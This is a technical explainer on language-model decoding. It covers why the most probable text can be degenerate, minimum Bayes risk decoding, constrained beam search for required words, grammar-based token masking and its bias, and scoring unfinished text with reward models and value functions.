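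In "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration", 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed for each sampling method. A classifier then tried to tell human from machine text using these ratings and the model's probabilities. A higher score means that the two are harder to tell apart. Top-p sampling scored 0.97, top-k sampling 0.94 with $k = 640$ but 0.19 with $k = 40$, and unrestricted sampling 0.67. The top-p and top-k scores needed an adjustment because both methods give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, which makes their output easy to identify. The comparison didn't include greedy decoding or beam search, so the evidence against those two methods comes from perplexity, loop counts and sample passages.

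*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) found that repetition varies almost linearly with the logarithm of perplexity. Text sampled with a small $k$ or $p$ grew more predictable as it got longer and ended in repetition, while text sampled with large values grew less predictable and ended in incoherence. The paper's method adjusts $k$ during generation to hold perplexity at a chosen level. This aims to keep the text's probability within a range, whereas beam search looks for the most probable text.

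### Is the mode just untypical?

Researchers disagree about why the most probable text is often not the best. One view is that the most probable outcome of a random process is often unlike its typical outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Each sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. Someone who tosses the coin 100 times will get between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time and will practically never get 100.

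Eikema and Aziz make this argument about translation. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations among these samples covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. Coverage was much lower on other text. When so many translations share the probability, the most probable one gives little information about the rest.

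Eikema and Aziz also checked whether the models had learned the statistics of real translations. Samples from the models resembled human translations reasonably well in length, word frequencies and word order. Beam search outputs matched these statistics less closely and were usually too short. They conclude that searching for the most probable translation is at least partly at fault, and that critics had blamed the models for errors caused by the decoding procedure.

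The most probable text can be untypical, but that doesn't explain why it would be bad. An untypical translation might be unusually plain but correct, and Stahlberg and Byrne's most probable translations of a suitable length were good. Errors in the models also contribute. If GPT-2 had matched human text perfectly, its unrestricted samples would have had the same average perplexity as human text, but the samples averaged 22.73 and human text averaged 12.38.

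### A little noise in the training data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model's most probable text can be degenerate if the training data contain a small amount of noise concentrated on a few texts.

Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally common. In a fraction $\epsilon$ of training examples, one of 10 bad outputs replaces the translation, again with equal probability. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\epsilon/10$. A good translation remains the mode as long as

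$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{20} > \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \epsilon < \frac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. The same calculation puts the limit at about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable output is a bad one, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws. Good answers to open-ended requests split their probability among so many texts that almost any repeated bad text can be more probable than each of them.

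Sampling is vulnerable to the opposite kind of noise, which is spread over many texts. If every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a perfect model's samples will contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. The mode will have no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice at every word. Temperature and top-p sampling protect against this kind of noise, which helps explain their success.

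Yoshida and colleagues tested their account with the exact search described above. For a Chinese-to-English translation model, the mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and the rate rose with the length of the source. The probability of an empty translation fell as the source got longer, but the probability of each individual good translation fell even faster, as the noise account predicts.

They then excluded the empty mode by searching for the most probable translation of a specific length. They found the following translations for a news headline about a bombing in Thailand.

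| Required length | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| none | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty translation would turn up only about once in 2,700 random draws, yet it is five times as probable as the full sentence in the last row. In the examples, the most probable text of a required length was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that length was sufficient. The same was true for a small model that writes stories. The search was limited to 12 tokens because it takes so much computation, so the result doesn't show whether the most probable longer texts would fall into the loops that Holtzman and colleagues observed.

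For longer texts, they used an approximate method. It is a beam search that looks for text with a wanted attribute $a$, such as a certain length, and by Bayes' rule its score for a prefix is

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + \log P(a \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t),$$

apart from a constant. A trained classifier estimates the second term. In translation with a beam width of 5, Yoshida and colleagues compared this search with one that simply forbids the end token until the text reaches the length of the human translation. The classifier-guided search found the more probable text in 62.5% of cases and the less probable one in 26.4%. It scored 63.9 against 59.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning, and 17.3 against 17.4 on BLEU. Higher probability and higher quality can therefore go together, although a real system wouldn't know the length of the human translation in advance.

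They also applied the method to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model with 7 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. Human raters preferred the method's answers in 55.0% of comparisons and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. This is weaker support for the noise account because a reward model had labelled the classifier's training examples as good or bad. The search therefore steered towards quality in general, not just away from degenerate text, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

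The argument proves that a little concentrated noise would be enough to spoil the mode of a perfect model, but not that noise is the cause in any given model. A real model may also give empty texts more probability than their share of the training data warrants. Eikema and Aziz mention related evidence from a 2018 study by Ott and colleagues, who found that when some "translations" in the training data merely copy the source, the model gives copies too much probability, and wider beams then return copies more often. Length normalisation doesn't help with copies, because they have about the right length.

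### Evenly spread information

Meister and colleagues approached the puzzle from the other side and asked why narrow beams work so well. They looked for an objective that beam search optimises exactly. Let the surprisal of a token be its negative log-probability, $u_t(v) = -\log P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. Their objective subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of a text:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \Big( u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v) \Big)^2.$$

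The penalty is zero if every token is the most probable one at its position, and it grows quickly when a token is much less probable than the best alternative. With $\lambda = 0$, the highest-scoring text is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the highest-scoring text becomes the output of greedy decoding, and a version of the formula for sets of $k$ texts gives the output of beam search with width $k$.

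In the earlier example, the empty translation has a probability of 0.0001. If the most probable first token has a probability of 0.5, the penalty for ending the text at once is $(\log 5{,}000)^2$, or about 72.5. The 20-token translation has no penalty if every token is the most probable at its position, and it then scores higher than the empty one for any $\lambda$ above about 0.014.

Meister and colleagues connect this penalty to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that when speakers can express the same content in several grammatical ways, they prefer the one that spreads information evenly. For example, an optional "that" signals a relative clause before its content arrives. Meister and colleagues argue that narrow beams succeed partly because they avoid sudden jumps in surprisal, and people like text without such jumps.

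In their translation experiments, BLEU rose as the surprisals within each sentence became more even. Exact search with the penalty came close to the quality of the best beam search. The penalty also limited the loss of quality from wide beams. At a width of 500, plain beam search scored 14.66 BLEU, while the alternatives they tested scored between 35.11 and 36.35.

These results show that the penalty works, but they give only limited support to the explanation. The alternatives at width 500 included plain length normalisation, which doesn't measure evenness, so much of the improvement probably came from avoiding overly short texts. The penalties that measured evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worse than the others. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because those penalties don't also discourage high surprisal.

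The account also doesn't carry over to stories. A repetitive loop has very even surprisal, while Holtzman and colleagues found that token probabilities vary much more in human text than in beam search output. The hypothesis only concerns choices between ways of saying the same thing, which roughly describes choosing between translations of a sentence, but not choosing what happens next in a story.

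### Choosing the text that agrees with the others

Eikema and Aziz propose to give up the mode as a target and to use minimum Bayes risk decoding instead. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes it as a rule that considers how much a translation differs from other likely translations. It needs a utility function $u(h, y)$, which measures how good the candidate $h$ would be if $y$ were the right answer. In translation this can be a similarity score such as BLEU. The rule picks the candidate with the highest expected utility under the model:

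$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(h, y) \;\approx\; \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(h, y^{(s)}).$$

The exact sum runs over all possible texts, so in practice a program draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and averages over them. The same samples can also serve as candidates.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.28 and each of three paraphrases 0.24, so the empty translation is the mode. Suppose also that the utility is 1 for identical texts, 0.7 for two different paraphrases and 0 for a paraphrase and the empty translation. The expected utility of the empty translation is then 0.28. Each paraphrase also gets partial credit for its similarity to the other two, so its expected utility is 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.48, or about 0.58. Choosing the text with the highest expected utility therefore selects a paraphrase.

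Searching for the mode is a special case of this rule. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the expected utility of a text is its probability. That utility is an odd choice for translation because it scores a near-perfect paraphrase no higher than an empty output.

Eikema and Aziz report that a sampling-based approximation gave results competitive with beam search and did particularly well where the model was more uncertain. But comparing each of 100 samples with every other takes nearly 10,000 evaluations of the utility, and the chosen text can reflect flaws in the similarity score. The method also needs reasonably good samples, because if most of them are bad, the one most similar to the rest may be bad too.

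### What holds for instruction-tuned models

Most of this evidence comes from translation systems and from base models such as GPT-2. Developers now usually train a base model further on requests paired with full answers, a step called instruction tuning. This improves the model's most probable output but doesn't fully fix it. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions and found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them with LLaMA-7B, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of that model.

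Alpaca's mode was also a placeholder for missing output on 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The instructions for which these two tuned models had empty modes were generally open-ended, while most of those for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. This fits the view that the mode is most reliable when the probability is split among few good answers. All three models are small and date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

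The pattern also matches the common advice on where to use beam search. Wang and colleagues consider it a good choice for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and a poorer one for dialogue and stories. They rely on older studies, and even in translation and summarisation the advantage can be small or absent. Beam search beat greedy decoding by one BLEU point in Stahlberg and Byrne's test, but greedy decoding did better in the summarisation test by Kasai and colleagues.

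Beam search fits poorly with reasoning tasks in which a system makes several attempts, because its candidates are usually near-copies of one another. Researchers often measure performance on these tasks by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If the ten attempts are near-copies that succeed or fail together, pass@10 stays close to 20%.

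*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of diverse beam search and stochastic beam search, the two variants designed to avoid near-copies. Both did worse than sampling on pass@k. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and were testing their own sampling method, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, ordinary beam search produces less varied candidates, so it is unlikely to do better on this measure.

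In their other results, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, solved 38.1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. With 32 independent samples per problem, at least one was correct for about 69% of the problems. But a user needs a single answer, so one of the samples has to be chosen. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, which is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. With 32 samples, it was right for 53.7% of the problems. For roughly another 15%, the model had produced a correct answer that the vote did not select.

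## How can search force required words or formats into the text?

Some preferences are yes-or-no requirements. A translation must use the client's name for a product, a recipe must include every listed ingredient, and a reply to another program must be valid JSON, a standard data format. Drawing samples until one meets the requirement is practical only if the model meets it fairly often. If one response in 10,000 does, this takes 10,000 draws on average. The alternative is to build the requirement into the search.

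### Why an ordinary beam loses rare words

Suppose an image caption has to contain "dalmatian". After "A", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "spotted" 0.1 and "dalmatian" 0.002. A beam search of width 2 keeps "A dog" and "A spotted" and drops "A dalmatian". Every valid caption loses log-probability where it includes the improbable word, but a candidate that includes it early competes with candidates that haven't included it yet. The same thing happens in later rounds, so the search usually finishes without the word.

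A large bonus for the word causes the opposite problem. Candidates containing the word outrank all others as soon as they appear, so the search puts it at or near the start, even if it doesn't fit there.

### Grid beam search

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, proposed comparing each candidate only with others that have covered the same number of required tokens. Grid beam search keeps a separate beam, or row, for each number. In every round, a row receives its own candidates extended by any token and candidates from the row below extended by a required token, and keeps the best $k$. A text can finish only in the top row, where it contains all the required tokens.

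In the caption example, the bottom row keeps "A dog" and "A spotted", and the top row keeps "A dalmatian". If the model gives "dalmatian" a probability of 0.05 after "A spotted" and "runs" a probability of 0.2 after "A dalmatian", the top row then ranks "A spotted dalmatian" (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005) above "A dalmatian runs" (0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004). The model's probabilities therefore determine where the word goes. If a candidate has begun a required phrase, the search can extend it only with the phrase's next token.

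Hokamp and Liu simulated a translator who corrects a draft by supplying up to three missing words at a time. From English to German, three rounds of corrections raised BLEU from 18.4 to 43.9. Much of this gain is expected, since the supplied words came from the human translation used for scoring. The researchers also tested whether placement mattered by using grid beam search to force an automatically extracted list of technical terms into translations of software manuals. For German, this raised BLEU from 26.2 to 28.0, while inserting the same terms at random positions lowered it to 25.2. For French, however, putting the terms at the front of the sentence raised BLEU by 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 for grid beam search.

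### Sharing one beam

Grid beam search needs more computation as requirements accumulate, because every required token adds a row of $k$ candidates. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead divides one beam of fixed width among the rows. With a width of 5 and four required tokens, each of the five rows gets one place. Early in a text the upper rows are empty, so their places go to the nearest rows with candidates to spare. In each round, the search considers the $k$ best extensions overall, and also extends every prefix by each required token it still lacks and by its most probable next token, so that some candidates always make progress.

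The table compares how much computation each method needs for five required words of one token each and a beam width of 10. It includes an earlier method by Anderson and colleagues (2017), which keeps a beam for every possible subset of the requirements.

| Method | Candidates compete if they have met | Prefixes per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | anything | 10 |
| One beam per subset | the same requirements | up to 320 |
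| Grid beam search | the same number of requirements | up to 60 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | the same number, within one shared beam | 10 |

With a beam width of 10, dynamic beam allocation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence, roughly three times as long as unconstrained search, no matter how many words Post and Vilar forced. When they forced three random words from the human translation, it scored 26.7 BLEU, against 25.6 for a grid beam search with a similar running time. But when four forced words shared a beam of width 5, BLEU fell below the unconstrained score.

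The method guarantees that a required word appears, even if the word is wrong. One German test sentence means that someone is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. Forcing "Hamburg" into the translation changed the city, and forcing "weak", which doesn't fit the sentence, produced "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin."

These experiments are also further evidence of model error, because forcing even one word from the human translation lowered the model's score for its output but raised BLEU. Post and Vilar tried to use this by choosing likely words automatically, but it didn't work, so the benefit depends on someone knowing the right words.

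### Why hard words come last

Candidates in the same row have covered the same number of required tokens, but not necessarily the same ones. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) shows that this biases the search towards including easy words first. Its example uses a width of 3 and four required tokens, a, b, c and d, ordered from most to least common. Texts that begin with rarer tokens are slightly more probable overall, so the best text is "dcba". After one round, all four tokens are compared in the same row, and the search drops "d" because it has the lowest probability so far. This comparison is unfair because the surviving candidates still have to include "d" later. The search can no longer find "dcba" and favours texts that leave "d" until last.

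Their remedy, fair grid beam search, charges each candidate in advance for the required tokens it lacks. For single-token requirements, the score is

$$\log P(\text{prefix}) + \sum_{w\ \text{missing}} \log \bar p(w),$$

where $\bar p(w)$ is the average probability that the model has given to token $w$ during the search so far. Suppose that "dog" and "dalmatian" are both required and have average probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. One candidate contains "dog" and has a probability of 0.02, while another contains "dalmatian" and has 0.0004. Grid beam search prefers the first. The fair version compares 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 with 0.0004 × 0.01 = 0.000004 and prefers the second.

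Papay and Klinger tested this on 1,000 sets of five random words with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Under grid beam search, rarer words tended to come later in the text (the correlation between a word's frequency and its position was −0.10). The fair version had no significant correlation. It also reduced the average negative log-probability of the texts from 60.81 to 60.48, making a typical text about 1.4 times as probable. Keeping one beam per subset reduced the average to 58.40, about seven times the improvement, but took 47 seconds per text, compared with 22 for the fair version.

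The effect was larger with Llama 3.1 8B on CommonGen, a benchmark where models write an everyday sentence containing given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The correlation went from −0.28 to −0.06, and the average log-probability improved by more than 1, a factor of at least 2.7 in probability. The experiments didn't measure whether the sentences read better, which higher probability doesn't guarantee.

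### Logical combinations and looking ahead

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) allows requirements that combine "and", "or" and "not". The user writes a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause gives one or more alternatives. For a recipe, the user might require (steak or beef) and (garlic) and (not pork).

The search tracks whether each clause holds and whether that could still change. After "Fry the garlic", the garlic clause holds permanently, the steak clause can still be met, and the pork clause holds but could be broken later. In each round the search drops candidates that have permanently broken a clause, along with those that rank too low on probability or on the number of clauses met. It then groups the rest by which clauses they have permanently met, and fills the $k$ places by taking the best candidate from each group in turn. A candidate with "dalmatian"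 therefore isn't ranked directly against one with "dog". If there are more groups than places, the search drops the weakest groups.

Within a group, a candidate gets partial credit for a phrase it has begun, such as half the bonus for "apple" when "apple tree" is required. The method uses the same number of model evaluations as ordinary beam search. Lu and colleagues compared the methods on CommonGen with a version of GPT-2 trained for the task.

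| Method | Required words included | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 |
| Grid beam search | 97.2% | 16.8 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.4% | 18.6 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 |

The two older methods included more of the required words than beam search but produced worse sentences, while NeuroLogic improved on both measures. Some of its advantage probably comes from accepting any form of a word, such as "run", "runs" or "running". In recipe writing, it reduced invented ingredients from 14.3% of the number requested to 0.6%.

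NeuroLogic scores a candidate only on the text it already contains. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of what comes next, an idea taken from A\* search, a classic method for finding short paths. For each candidate, the program generates a short continuation and finds the highest probability that a missing phrase receives anywhere in it. It then multiplies the logarithm of this probability by a weight and adds the result to the candidate's score.

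Suppose the text must include "snow" and the next word could be "summer", with probability 0.4, or "winter", with probability 0.3. In the continuation, "snow" reaches a probability of 0.01 after "summer" and 0.2 after "winter". With a weight of 1, the search scores "summer" at 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 and "winter" at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so it chooses "winter".

When a sentence had to contain "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while the lookahead version produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth". With GPT-2 used as released, lookahead raised the average human rating from 2.50 to 2.70 out of 3, higher than any tested method achieved with the specially trained GPT-2. Looking 5 to 7 tokens ahead worked best, probably because longer predictions are less reliable. Generating these continuations requires extra model evaluations,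 which NeuroLogic without lookahead avoids.

With current models, the usual approach is to list the required words in the prompt. Papay and Klinger consider this sufficient when the instructions are easy to follow and an occasional failure is acceptable.

### Masking illegal tokens

A format such as JSON or the database language SQL restricts every token of the text. Token masking enforces it by removing, at each step, all the tokens after which no legal text is possible. If $A$ is the set of tokens that remain, the new probabilities are

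$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{prefix})}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w \mid \text{prefix})} \quad \text{for } v \in A,$$

and zero for all other tokens. A parser, a program that checks text against a formal grammar, determines which tokens belong in $A$. One complication, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes, is that a model's token may cover several of the grammar's symbols or only part of one. According to *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), current engines keep the cost low by compiling the grammar in advance or by updating the parser's state after every token.

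Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every finished text is legal under this procedure, because the procedure allows the end token only when the text so far is complete. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the model may never finish, and that a legal program may still do the wrong thing.

Masking also changes how often the model produces each legal text. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only legal texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a", it ends the text 10% of the time and otherwise adds another "a", which is illegal. After "b", it adds "a" 1% of the time and otherwise adds another "b", which is illegal. After "ba", it always stops.

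| Legal text | Probability under the base model | Share of all legal texts | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 93.75% | 60% |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 6.25% | 40% |

Sampling from the base model and discarding illegal texts would produce "ba" about 6% of the time, while masking produces it 40% of the time. Both first tokens are legal, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. Only one second token is legal after each, and masking raises its probability to 1, whether it was 0.1 or 0.01 before. Masking therefore doesn't account for how rarely "b" leads to a legal text.

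The distortion can occur even with an ordinary model. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits. The legal strings are 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. Each legal string should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by $h$, the probability that the base model would finish with a legal text after that token. This is a value function for a reward of 1 for legal texts and 0 for illegal ones. In the example, $h$ is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b", which restores the right proportions. Computing $h$ means adding up the probabilities of all legal completions, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate $h$ from the parser's state.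 Using these estimates reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Samplers that correct the distortion through repeated draws can be much slower.

A beam search can avoid part of the problem by using the mask only to drop illegal tokens and ranking candidates by their original log-probabilities. If the first-token probabilities in the example were 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b", the original scores would still rank "a" first, at 0.04 against 0.006, while the rescaled ones would rank "ba" first, at 0.6 against 0.4. Even with the original scores, the search may drop a good prefix early.

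The distortion matters more when $h$ varies more among the legal tokens. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) warns of systematic bias when the variation is large, particularly for uses that rely on the probabilities of the outputs. If the prompt already leads the model to follow the format almost every time, $h$ is close to 1 after every likely legal token, and masking changes little.

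## How can an unfinished text be scored for a quality that shows only at the end?

A reward model scores complete responses, but a search has to drop prefixes long before any response is complete. If the requirement is a format, a parser can often detect early that a prefix violates it. Helpfulness and correctness are rarely clear that early. For example, a response that begins "It depends on two things" could turn out to be excellent or useless.

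To know what score a prefix deserves, one first has to decide what the steered output should look like.

### The tilted distribution

Aiming only for the highest reward would push the output towards unusual texts, where a reward model is least reliable. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers use the same objective when they train models on human preferences. For a fixed prompt, let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability of a complete response $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $q(y)$ its probability under the steered procedure. The objective is

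$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the expected reward, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best choice of $q$ is the tilted distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

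$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is zero if $q$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal distribution.

One extra unit of reward multiplies a text's probability, relative to other texts, by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger steering. (Some papers write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.)

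### The value of a prefix

A program generates one token at a time, so it needs the next-token probabilities of the tilted distribution. The probability of a prefix $s$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. Under the tilted distribution, this sum equals $p(s)V(s)/Z$, where

$$V(s) = \text{average of } e^{r(y)/\beta} \text{ over the base model's completions } y \text{ of } s.$$

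Dividing the probability of the extended prefix by that of the original one gives the next-token rule, which Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\, \frac{V(s \circ v)}{V(s)}.$$

The steered procedure multiplies each token's base probability by the value $V$ of the prefix it leads to, then rescales. This value function is the ideal score for sampling from the tilted distribution.

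Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and a response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The base model begins with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Its completions are correct 20% of the time after A and 80% of the time after B. A correct response has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.39, and an incorrect one a weight of 1.

| First token | Base probability | $V$ | Product | New probability |
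|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.28 | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7.39 = 6.11 | 1.83 | 0.53 |

Changing only the first-token probabilities raises the share of correct responses from 38% to 52%. Applying the rule to the later tokens too raises it to 82%. Token A keeps a substantial probability because it also leads to some correct responses. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, token B's probability rises only to 0.63.

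The tilted distribution scores 0.62 on the objective, and the unsteered base model scores 0.38. Sampling from the base model and discarding every incorrect response scores 0.52, because the reward is always 1 but the divergence of 0.97 subtracts 0.48.

The function $h$ from token masking is the special case of $V$ in which legal texts have weight 1 and illegal texts have weight 0.

Knowing $V$ exactly would greatly reduce the computation needed. Without it, one can still sample from the tilted distribution by drawing complete responses and accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this method's running time grows with the largest factor by which steering raises the probability of any complete response. With $V$, the time depends on the largest such factor for a single token. If steering at most doubles the probability of each token, the factor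 for a 100-token response can still reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

Unfortunately, computing $V$ exactly is impractical for the same reason as computing $h$, so real systems approximate it.

### Average value and best-completion value

$V$ averages over what the base model would write next. One could instead score a prefix by the reward of its best possible completion, but the two scores can rank prefixes in opposite orders. Suppose that 1% of the completions of prefix A earn a reward of 10 and the rest earn 0, while every completion of prefix B earns 5. The table shows $\beta \log V$, which is in the same units as the reward, so that the two can be compared.

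| Score | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.1 | 5 |
| $\beta \log V$ with $\beta = 2$ | 1.8 | 5 |
| $\beta \log V$ with $\beta = 1$ | 5.4 | 5 |
| Reward of the best completion | 10 | 5 |

$\beta \log V$ approaches the average reward as $\beta$ grows and the reward of the best completion as $\beta$ shrinks. Papers use "value function" for all of these quantities, so it helps to check the definition.

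The right choice depends on how the text will continue. If the base model writes the rest without further steering, A will almost always disappoint, and the average reward is the better guide. Best-completion value is useful only if the later search can find the best completion. It also doesn't account for how improbable that completion is. Even a badly mistaken opening has an excellent completion that withdraws the mistake and starts again, though the base model may almost never write it.

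Rashid, Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue for scoring a prefix by its best completion in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). Checking every completion is impossible, so they require the score of a prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this condition holds at every position, the score of each prefix equals the score of its best completion. Training alternates between the usual preference loss on complete responses and a loss that penalises violations of the condition on prefixes taken from preferred responses.

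### Four practical scores

Most systems use one of four approximations, each of which relies on a different assumption.

| Score for a prefix | Assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model applied to the prefix | its score for an unfinished text reflects how the completions will turn out | one reward-model evaluation per candidate |
| Lookahead: complete the text and score the result | a few completions represent the rest | generating the completions |
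| A trained value function | the network is accurate on the prefixes that the search reaches | sampling completions and training on them |
| Log-ratio of a tuned to an untuned model | the tuned model is close to the tilted distribution | running two additional models |

### Applying a reward model to prefixes

The simplest approach gives the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model and treats the score as if the response were complete. ARGS, a 2024 method, adds this score to the log-probability of each possible next token. It needs no training beyond that of the reward model.

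Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that a reward model's training does not determine its scores for prefixes, because the training loss compares only complete responses. They prove that a model with the lowest possible loss can give prefixes arbitrary scores. In their example, a reward model scores complete responses correctly but gives every prefix a score of 0. Steering with it would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until the last token.

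This proof shows what the training allows, but trained networks may behave differently. A network that has learned to recognise rude sentences in complete responses will probably recognise them in unfinished ones too. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well reward models handle prefixes.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested how well a reward model scores unfinished responses, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and checked whether the model gave the higher score to the start of the preferred response. It did for 57% of the pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

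The reward models aren't the only cause of these low figures, because the first few tokens may contain little information about which response is better. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the prefixes, as stand-ins for human judges. The two models' choices matched the label of the complete pair less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable evidence. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the correlation between a reward model's scores for unfinished and finished responses rose steadily as the text grew. Some rise is inevitable, since a longer prefix contains more of the final response. The result is better support for scoring prefixes late in a response than for pruning early.

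Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) report in *GenARM* that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer. For a benchmark with long answers, they had to reduce the weight on the reward from 1.5 to 0.4 to prevent this.

### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to include prefixes in the training data. They cut the responses in each pair to many different lengths and assume that the start of the preferred response is better than the start of the other. This is often false for an individual pair, because a bad response can begin well, but the errors average out over many pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores predicts how often a response that begins with the first prefix is preferred to one that begins with the second. The resulting score resembles a value function, but it averages over the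 responses in the preference data rather than the base model's completions.

One of their experiments changes the scorer but keeps greedy token selection. As measured by a separate reward model, training the scorer on prefixes raised the average score for summaries of Reddit posts from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.06, with standard errors of about 0.2. It made no measurable difference on HH-RLHF dialogues, where both versions scored −0.97. Their method also doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. They prove that its next-token probabilities combine two tilted distributions, one over prefixes of the current length and one over prefixes a token shorter.

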